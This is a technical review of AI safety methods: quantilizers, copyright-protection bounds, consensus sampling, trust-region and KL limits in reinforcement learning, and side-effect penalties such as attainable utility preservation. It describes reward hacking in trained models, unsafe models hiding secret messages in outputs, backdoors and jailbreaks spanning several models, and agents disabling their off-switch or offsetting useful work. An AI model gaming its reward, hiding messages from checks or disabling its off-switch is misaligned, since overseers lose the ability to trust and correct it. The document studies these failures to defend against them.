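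This does not contradict the bound of 1/q. A reference policy that gives all three outcomes equal probability stays alive two thirds of the time, and a bound on a multiple of two thirds excludes nothing. But if the reference policy comes from human staff who seize resources without permission in one task out of a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 does so in at most one out of 10,000, whatever its goal. A quantilizer's restraint has to come from its reference policy, so one that starts from random behaviour has little.

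### A model that has never read the book

For most tasks it is difficult to find a source that is safe in every respect. Copyright is a special case, because a model that has never seen a book is very unlikely to reproduce it by chance. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use such models as the baseline. They call a model near access-free if, for each copyrighted work, its answers stay close to those of a safe model trained without that work. Let p(V) be the probability that the model's answer is substantially similar to the work, and safe(V) the same probability for the safe model. In the strict version of the definition,

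p(V) ≤ 2^k · safe(V)

for every prompt. The number k counts bits, and each additional bit doubles the permitted ratio. A k of about 6.6 corresponds to a factor of 100, the same as a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

Because a developer cannot train a separate safe model for every book, Vyas and colleagues divide the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For any given book, at least one model was therefore trained without it. They then combine the models by giving each possible answer the smaller of its two probabilities and scaling the results up until they add to 1.

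Suppose each of the two models recites a poem from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and otherwise produces the same ordinary text as the other model. Each poem has zero probability under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model recites neither. The ordinary text becomes twice as likely as under either model, which means k is 1. If the two models had less in common, the scaling factor would be larger and the guarantee weaker.

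A second method works with any existing model. It draws an answer from the model and, if the model gives that answer more than 2^k times the probability that one of the safe models does, discards it and draws again. Discarding some answers makes the others more likely, so the final ratio is somewhat larger than 2^k. If the method discards half of all answers, the guarantee weakens by one bit, from k to k + 1.

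The bound allows copying when the safe model would copy too. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, even a model that never saw the poem in training will do so. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copying.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. In one proof, which uses many prompts, a safe model answers each prompt with 0 or 1 by flipping a coin. A second model stores its training data as a string of zeros and ones and answers each prompt with the next digit. No answer is more than twice as likely as it would be under the coin, so the second model is near access-free with k = 1. But a user who sends enough prompts obtains all of the data. Cohen shows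 that this can happen at any k above zero, although a smaller k requires more prompts. The quantilizer's ten-step problem is the same, with steps in place of answers.

The other proof needs only one prompt. When Vyas and colleagues combine two models, k depends on the prompt and can become very large where the models disagree. Cohen constructs a training method that files each work under its ideas, which copyright does not protect, so that a prompt stating those ideas returns the full text. A user who described the theme of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could receive the whole book, as long as no other work in the data had the same ideas. The proof shows that the definition does not by itself prevent copying, although no developer would choose this training method and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

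Cohen also reviews earlier objections. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi got a protected model to produce infringing outputs reliably, but they had altered the protection method somewhat, so their result is not conclusive. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that the baseline is wrong in law, because copiers cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. Others doubt that developers can remove duplicates thoroughly enough. If a book's text also appears in reviews and fan sites, both halves of the data may contain it, in which case neither model is safe.

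Cohen's alternative compares whole sessions rather than single answers. If the probability that a user copies a work, over any number of prompts, is small enough with a model trained without that work, it must also be small with the real model. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if no copyrighted material appears in more than one item of the data. However, the bound grows with the number of copyrighted works in the data, so Cohen regards the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

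### Consensus sampling

The copyright method requires knowing which model is safe for which work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that uses a group of models, some of which are safe, without the user having to know which ones. The paper addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The user sets s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps.

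1. The method picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It asks every model in the group how likely it would have been to give that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all of them.

If no answer passes within R rounds, the method abstains, meaning that it gives no answer at all.

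With three models, two of them safe, an ordinary answer might have probabilities of 0.8%, 0.9% and 1%. The two smallest average 0.85% and all three average 0.9%, so the method accepts the answer 0.85/0.9, or 94%, of the time. An answer with a hidden message might have a probability of 50% under the unsafe model and 0.01% under each of the others. The method accepts it only 0.06% of the time.

The bound follows from a short calculation. The probability that a round produces a particular answer is the average of all the models' probabilities for it, multiplied by the probability of acceptance. The average over all the models cancels, leaving the average of the s smallest probabilities. This is at most the average over the s safest models, whichever those are. Summing over all unsafe answers and R rounds gives a risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if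 R is 10 and two of three models each do harm once in a million times, the group does harm at most once in 100,000 times, however unsafe the third model is.

A low R therefore makes the method safer but also makes it abstain more often. How often it abstains depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the probability they place on the same answers. If the two safe models in a group of three have an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, or 35% for ten rounds. To guarantee a probability below 10%, the user needs 22 rounds and has to accept a risk of up to 22 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both sides of this trade-off.

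For long texts, the overlap between models may be tiny. Two good models asked for an essay will write different ones, and each may give the other's essay a negligible probability. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect the method to suit short or tightly constrained answers better, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. One of three image sources hid a made-up credit card number in every picture it produced, and the other two were ordinary. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so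 their overlap was complete, and the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 100%, which made it conspicuous. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check.

A weakness that several models share causes more trouble than a single bad model. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave on a certain prompt, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more models than the method allows to be unsafe. But a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, often works on many models at once. When it does, even the safest models in the group are unsafe for that prompt, so a cap of R times their risk gives no protection.

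Like the other bounds, this one applies to a single prompt. Kalai and colleagues show that one answer can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits when R is ten rounds. The card number in their test took 67 bits, so an unsafe model would need at least 20 answers to reveal it. Users can also weaken the bound by resending a prompt each time the model abstains, which in effect raises R and the permitted risk.

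*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and that unsafe models can make things worse by working together. If these models give good answers a very low probability, the method rejects more good answers, and a larger share of the answers that get through are bad. Kalai and colleagues' bound still holds, because it limits how often a prompt gets an unsafe answer, not the share of unsafe answers among those users receive.

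The proposed replacement, reliable consensus sampling, never abstains. It runs the same R rounds, but if every answer is rejected, it goes back to those that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the probabilities given by the models that favour it most, then picks the answer with the highest total. In the experiments reported with it, it gave safer and more useful results than the original in about the same time.

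The final selection adds a term to the bound. The risk is at most R times the safe models' average, plus the probability that all R rounds fail multiplied by the risk of the final selection. The proof treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But for three models with an overlap of 0.2 and ten rounds, up to 35% of prompts could reach the final selection, where the ratio to the safe models no longer limits the risk. More rounds would reduce that figure but raise the first term. For long essays with almost no overlap, nearly every prompt would reach the final selection, and the original method would have given no answer to these prompts.

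## Should training limit changes to a model by ratio or by distance?

Quantilizers and consensus sampling restrict how a system chooses from given probabilities, whereas training changes the probabilities themselves. Developers can limit how much each update changes the model from the version just before it, or how much training as a whole changes it from a fixed reference policy. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that single updates are better limited by distance, meaning the amount of probability that moves, because this keeps training stable. For the total change, a distance limit is a poor safeguard against rare harmful outputs, which a ratio limit controls much better.

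### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes text one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws the next one according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one of four answers gets 1 and the others get 0, the good answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the rest have −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the good answer more likely and those of the others less likely.

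Limiting these changes helps keep training stable, because developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, and the batch becomes a less reliable guide as the model diverges from the version that generated it. Limits also help with safety, because the reward only approximates what people want. A model optimized too far for it may produce answers that score well but are bad, which researchers call reward hacking.

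### PPO's limit on ratios

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the standard method for this kind of training. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a good answer brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token in a bad answer brings no further gain once it has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability. The rule removes the incentive to leave the range, but it is not a strict cap. All tokens depend on the same internal numbers of the model, so an update meant for one token can push another past the limit.

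This relative limit affects rare and common tokens very differently. In one round of PPO, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. A token at 0.9 can fall to 0.72, a loss of 18 points, and its upper limit of 1.08 has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

This limit compounds because it is a ratio to the latest value. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises by the full 20% in each of 25 rounds, it ends at about 0.95.

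*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, loosens the upper limit. The paper reports that under the ordinary rule a model's answers to the same prompt soon became nearly identical. It attributes this to the tight upper limit on unlikely tokens, which a model needs in order to try new approaches. DAPO raises the upper ε to 0.28, though a token with a probability of 0.01 can still reach only 0.0128 in a round. It keeps the lower ε at 0.2 because a looser lower limit would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, raising the upper limit improved the score of the open model Qwen2.5-32B from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, so the new upper limit explains only a small part of the gain. These results concern accuracy and variety, not safety.

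### Limiting distance instead

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that PPO is wrong to limit changes by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. PPO allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 19 percentage points, because the ratio is 0.81. But it blocks any further increase once a probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, a change of less than one percentage point, because the ratio is 100.

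Their alternative, DPPO, limits a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. One option is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of all tokens. Computing this for a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO can instead use just the change in probability of the token the model wrote. It blocks an update if that change exceeds a fixed amount, such as 0.15 or 0.2, and the update would increase it further. This limit is absolute because it is the same number of percentage points whatever the starting probability. With a limit of 0.15, the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is too large, but a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.16.

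Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no limit on updates collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. The researchers then took one of the unstable methods and blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points after a bad answer. This prevented the collapse, even though such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A limit of 80 points was too loose to prevent it.

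DPPO's stability also depended on the baseline from which it measured changes. Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. Training stayed stable when DPPO used the probabilities from the program that generated the answers, but performance collapsed when it used the ones recalculated by the training program.

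In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more steadily than a PPO variant with a raised upper limit. *TROLL* (2025) also replaces clipping with a limit on divergence. For each token, it replaces the distribution that training proposes with the closest one within a set region around the old distribution.

Greater stability did not prevent reward hacking. Qi and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on rewards from another model that predicts human preferences. After 150 steps, DPPO had raised the reward to 51, compared with 37 for the PPO variant, and its answers also scored better on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality. By step 450 the reward had reached 70, but later versions did worse on AlpacaEval than the step-150 version. The researchers attribute this decline to reward hacking. Although each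 update stayed close to the previous version, the changes added up and moved the model too far.

### Limits on the total change

To limit the whole change, developers can penalize a model for departing from a frozen reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They often do so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the new probability of output x and Q(x) is its probability under the reference,

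KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

which is the average logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often the new model gives each output. Its unit is the nat.

Suppose a chatbot opens its replies with "Hello" half the time and "Hi" the other half, and training changes this to 70% and 30%. The KL divergence is 0.7 · ln 1.4 + 0.3 · ln 0.6, or about 0.082 nats. Now suppose a harmful reply becomes 10,000 times as likely, rising from one in a million to one in 100. The divergence is 0.01 · ln 10,000 + 0.99 · ln 0.99, which is also about 0.082 nats. The harmful reply's ratio is far larger, but KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, and this one has a weight of only 1%.

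A strict limit on ratios also limits KL divergence, but not the other way round. If no output may become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, as with a quantilizer whose q is 0.01, the divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a KL limit of 4.6 nats allows a harm with a reference probability of one in a million to reach 38%, while the ratio limit would keep it to at most one in 10,000.

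In practice, training usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this rule. It gives each output a probability proportional to

Q(x) · e^(reward/β)

If β is 0.1 and one answer earns one point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This factor has no fixed limit if rewards have none. But if all rewards lie within a range of width w, no output can become more than e^(w/β) times as likely as before. An absolute limit on the reward therefore makes the penalty limit the ratio too, at least for the exact solution.

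DAPO omits the KL penalty, leaving only the limit on single updates. It considers the penalty unnecessary because models that learn to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway. It also avoids a learned reward, which is prone to reward hacking, and checks only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

### Rare answers with extreme rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely when the reward sometimes contains very large errors. They split the reward into true usefulness and an error, and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

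Suppose the probability that an answer earns a reward above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. Under the reference model, one answer in a billion earns more than 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time adds at least about 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of roughly 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that earn more than a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by about as much, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The average reward can therefore grow as large as one likes while the divergence approaches zero.

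If the probability were e^(−t), a light-tailed function, the same gain would take about 10 nats in both cases. Extreme answers would then be so rare under the reference that making them more common would take many nats.

When usefulness is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a model that diverges only slightly from the reference can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful.

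Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that gave the best of these texts 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Earlier research found reward hacking despite KL penalties. Kwa and colleagues explain this by a link between errors and usefulness, which their favourable theorem assumes is absent. They note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme case. But it can also create a new error, since an agent that trades shares under a bounded reward has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

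### When the reference is an imitation

The reference model in RLHF only imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can be close to this imitation while being infinitely far from the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5% because its data cannot rule the action out. A new model that matches the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

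Cohen and colleagues show that this gap is hard to close with more data. Their ideal imitator considers every computer program that could explain people's past behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. When something unprecedented happens, the data contain no evidence of how people would respond, so the imitator must leave some probability for simple rules such as "from now on, do whatever earns the most reward". A trained agent can wait for such an event and then adopt that rule. The resulting KL divergence, in nats, depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal, and only indirectly on the amount of data. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the safe KL limit rises, but extremely slowly.

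The proof concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same strategy and succeeded part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

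Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty replies, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had a lower average per token, but empty replies were at least as frequent. A limit on the average would therefore have allowed more total divergence in longer conversations, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total.

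They also prove that total variation, one of the distances in DPPO, works much worse as a limit on the total change. Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, only the actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely under this limit. If the reference never takes a harmful action, a limit of 0.01 on total variation still lets the new model take it 1% of the time, while any finite KL limit forbids it. This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' results, which concern stability from one update to the next.

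The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible accounts of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. The copyright method of Vyas and colleagues does much the same with two models. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the accounts is correct, a model within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the trusted people. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

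### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of a total limit but change the measure. Chi-squared divergence is the new model's average ratio minus 1:

χ² = Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) − 1

This measure averages the ratios rather than their logarithms, so a large ratio on a rare output counts for far more. The table below applies four measures to the two changes in the chatbot. The last column uses each measure's value in the harmful case as the limit and shows how common the harm could become if its reference probability were one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

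| Measure | "Hello" rises from 50% to 70% | Harm rises from one in a million to 1% | Highest rate of harm if the reference rate is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.4% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.16 | 100 | 0.001% |
| Largest ratio | 1.4 | 10,000 | 0.000001% |

A safer reference model makes no difference under a limit on total variation and little under a limit on KL divergence. It helps considerably under a limit on chi-squared divergence, though less than under a strict ratio limit.

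Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for a reward that has a correlation of ρ with the true goal in situations the reference policy reaches. Measured in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

With ρ at 0.8, a measured gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the divergence rises to 9, the lower bound becomes negative, so the true result may be worse than the reference. Both bounds rely on an estimate of ρ and can be wrong if that estimate is wrong.

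This guarantee compares the situations that the two policies reach as well as their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step and end with dangerously different blood sugar. Limiting actions alone failed to beat the reference there, whichever divergence was used. The reference scored −72.6 on the true goal, where numbers closer to zero are better. Limiting both situations and actions scored −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, while training with no limit scored −599. Including situations in the limit therefore affected the score far more than the choice of divergence did.

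For chatbots that give a single reply, comparing actions is enough. One RLHF test used a larger reward model to represent the true goal. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a limit lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty scored 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. In a pandemic simulation, the best KL result was slightly better than the best chi-squared one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and optimizes for the worst case the assumptions allow.

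## What should an agent's side effects be measured against?

Limiting an agent's actions may not limit their effects, as Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation showed. An impact penalty targets the effects directly by reducing the agent's reward when it changes what it could still reach or achieve in its surroundings. To measure a change, the designer needs a baseline, and researchers have mainly tried three: the starting state, a world where the agent never acted, and a world where it skips only its current step. Each fails in some ordinary situations. For agents that handle email and calendars, recent work instead uses a list of what the user authorized.

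### A price on impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot that crosses a room should walk around a vase even if this takes slightly longer, but a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they use a penalty. At each step, the agent receives

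task reward − β · d(s, s′)

where s is the state of the surroundings after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the time saved by walking into the vase is worth less than the penalty, and the omelette is worth more.

This penalty is weighed against the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that each strength of the penalty leads to the same behaviour as some cap on impact. But the designer chooses the strength and may not know in advance which cap it implies.

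### Three baselines and how they fail

The simplest baseline is the state of the surroundings when the agent started, but this can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to walk to a certain spot. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

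A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after the rescue the robot receives a penalty at every step that the vase is still whole. Once it has collected its reward, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which undoes its useful work. Researchers call this offsetting.

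*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so doing nothing is never penalized. Once the robot has saved the vase, the next comparison starts from a world with an intact vase, so the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, the robot gets no penalty right after the action, because the vase is still whole. It also gets none when the vase breaks, because the vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step. The usual fix is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and compare the results.

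The simulation creates new problems because real agents do act afterwards. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that can jump but cannot plan its landing, since the simulated robot does nothing after take-off. They also describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to close it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for useful tidying up as well as for harmful offsetting.

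Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline here, but someone would have to define a similar default for every kind of task.

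In a chaotic environment, even a harmless movement can change many details, such as the weather weeks later. An agent that predicts these details well would find that almost every action has a large impact, so it might do nothing. Lindner and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two exact courses of events. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

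### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose d, the measure of difference. One option is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

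d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a world without chance events, it is γ^n, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away counts as 0.90 and an unreachable state as 0. If γ is 1, only irreversible changes matter.

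Suppose the only things that matter in a room are three vases. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are eight possible states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. With γ at 1, breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875.

The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. Relative reachability measures the share of all possible states that become unreachable, and breaking the first vase removes half of them however many vases there are. In a room with 20 vases, an agent under the stepwise baseline that has already broken ten would receive a penalty of less than 0.0005 for breaking the next. A fixed penalty per vase would not shrink, but the designer would have to know beforehand that vases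 matter.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(a) be the value of action a for goal i, meaning the most reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Later rewards count slightly less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

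Penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

and the agent receives

task reward − λ · Penalty(a)/Scale

where λ (lambda) sets the strength.

The method is meant for cases where the designer has specified the task badly and will correct it later. The designer can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if the robot breaks expensive equipment, the correct task becomes harder, and so do many others. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not among them.

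The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would permit this. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains may also lead the agent to avoid making desirable improvements. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and does not claim that it reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

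A measure of size alone can also favour harmful changes over harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalised for each unit of waste the plant releases. The agent would prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. A stronger penalty would not fix this, because the agent would shut down the plant before it switched to the harmless reaction.

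### What the scale term does

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale term because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies all of these rewards by 100, the goals stay the same, but without the division the penalty becomes 100 times as large. The scale can be the total value of doing nothing, Σ Q_i(∅), or the penalty for some mild reference action.

Dividing by the value of doing nothing makes the penalty relative. The table below shows the penalty for an action that raises the agent's attainable value by 10 units, with λ = 0.6. For comparison, the last column shows a fixed penalty of 0.03 per unit.

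| Value of doing nothing | Gain of 10 units as a percentage | Relative penalty | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000% | 60 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.3 |

If the action earns a task reward of 0.1, the relative penalty deters an agent for which doing nothing is worth 20, but not one for which it is worth 2,000. The first agent could accept a change of up to 3.3 units and the second a change of up to 333, whereas the fixed charge would limit both to 3.3. The ratio therefore allows larger changes by an agent for which doing nothing is worth more, even though an agent with more resources can usually do more harm.

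When the scale is close to zero, the ratio penalizes almost any change too heavily for the agent to make it. This helps if the scale is low because people are about to switch the agent off, since it deters the agent from disabling the switch. But it is dangerous if the scale is low because a car is about to crash, since it also deters the agent from braking. The ratio is undefined at exactly zero, so Turner and colleagues require the scale to be positive. A fixed penalty has neither effect, since it subtracts 0.3 for a gain of 10 units whether the agent brakes or escapes shutdown.

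The relative penalty for losses also cannot exceed λ if auxiliary rewards are never negative, because an action can destroy at most 100% of the value of doing nothing. With λ at 0.6, a task reward of 0.7 would outweigh the penalty for destroying everything, whether that is 20 units or 2,000. Under the fixed penalty per unit, these losses would be penalized by 0.6 and 60.

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, this ceiling had a practical use. An episode ended when the agent reached its goal, after which it could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty was then exactly λ, so the agent scored 1 − λ for reaching the goal. With λ above 1, it never finished the task, whichever auxiliary goals the researchers had drawn. A designer can therefore start with a λ that is known to be cautious and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this may fail, because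 the range of suitable values can be so narrow that a single reduction skips it and turns an idle agent into an unsafe one.

The ratio also penalizes gradual change less than sudden change. If an agent raises its attainable value from 100 to 1,147 in one action, the gain is 1,047% and the penalty is about 6.3. If it makes the same gain in 50 steps of 5% and each gain lasts, the total penalty is 50 times 0.03, or 1.5. A fixed penalty per unit would give the same total in both cases. A relative penalty on single steps therefore has the same weakness that cumulative budgets are meant to fix.

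Using a reference action as the scale keeps the measurement from changing when a constant is added to an auxiliary reward. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward at every time step, which does not change the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, as in the experiments, this raises the value of every action by 250. If doing nothing was worth 20, it is now worth 270, and a change of 10 units falls from 50% of that value to 3.7%. The difference in value between two actions stays the same, so a scale based on that difference is unaffected.

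However, a reference action can also have zero effect. If the action is one step forward and a wall blocks the robot, the scale is zero and dividing by it is undefined. If the step would knock over a can of paint, the scale becomes large and other damage looks small by comparison.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and measures in simple grid worlds, averaging 20 runs for each combination. A score of 1 meant the agent behaved as well as possible, and 0 meant it caused the side effect the test was designed to reveal.

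A badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty at all. In the sushi test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. In the vase test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while an agent that used relative reachability with the never-acted baseline and γ at 0.99 scored 0.

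The penalties were useful in a third test, where the shortest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner. The agent without a penalty took that route and scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three tests. But for each penalty and test, the researchers picked the best of eight values of β using a score that the agent could not see, and that a designer would not have without knowing which side effects to expect.

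Turner and colleagues used five tests. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. It had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
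| AUP with stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulation of the future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

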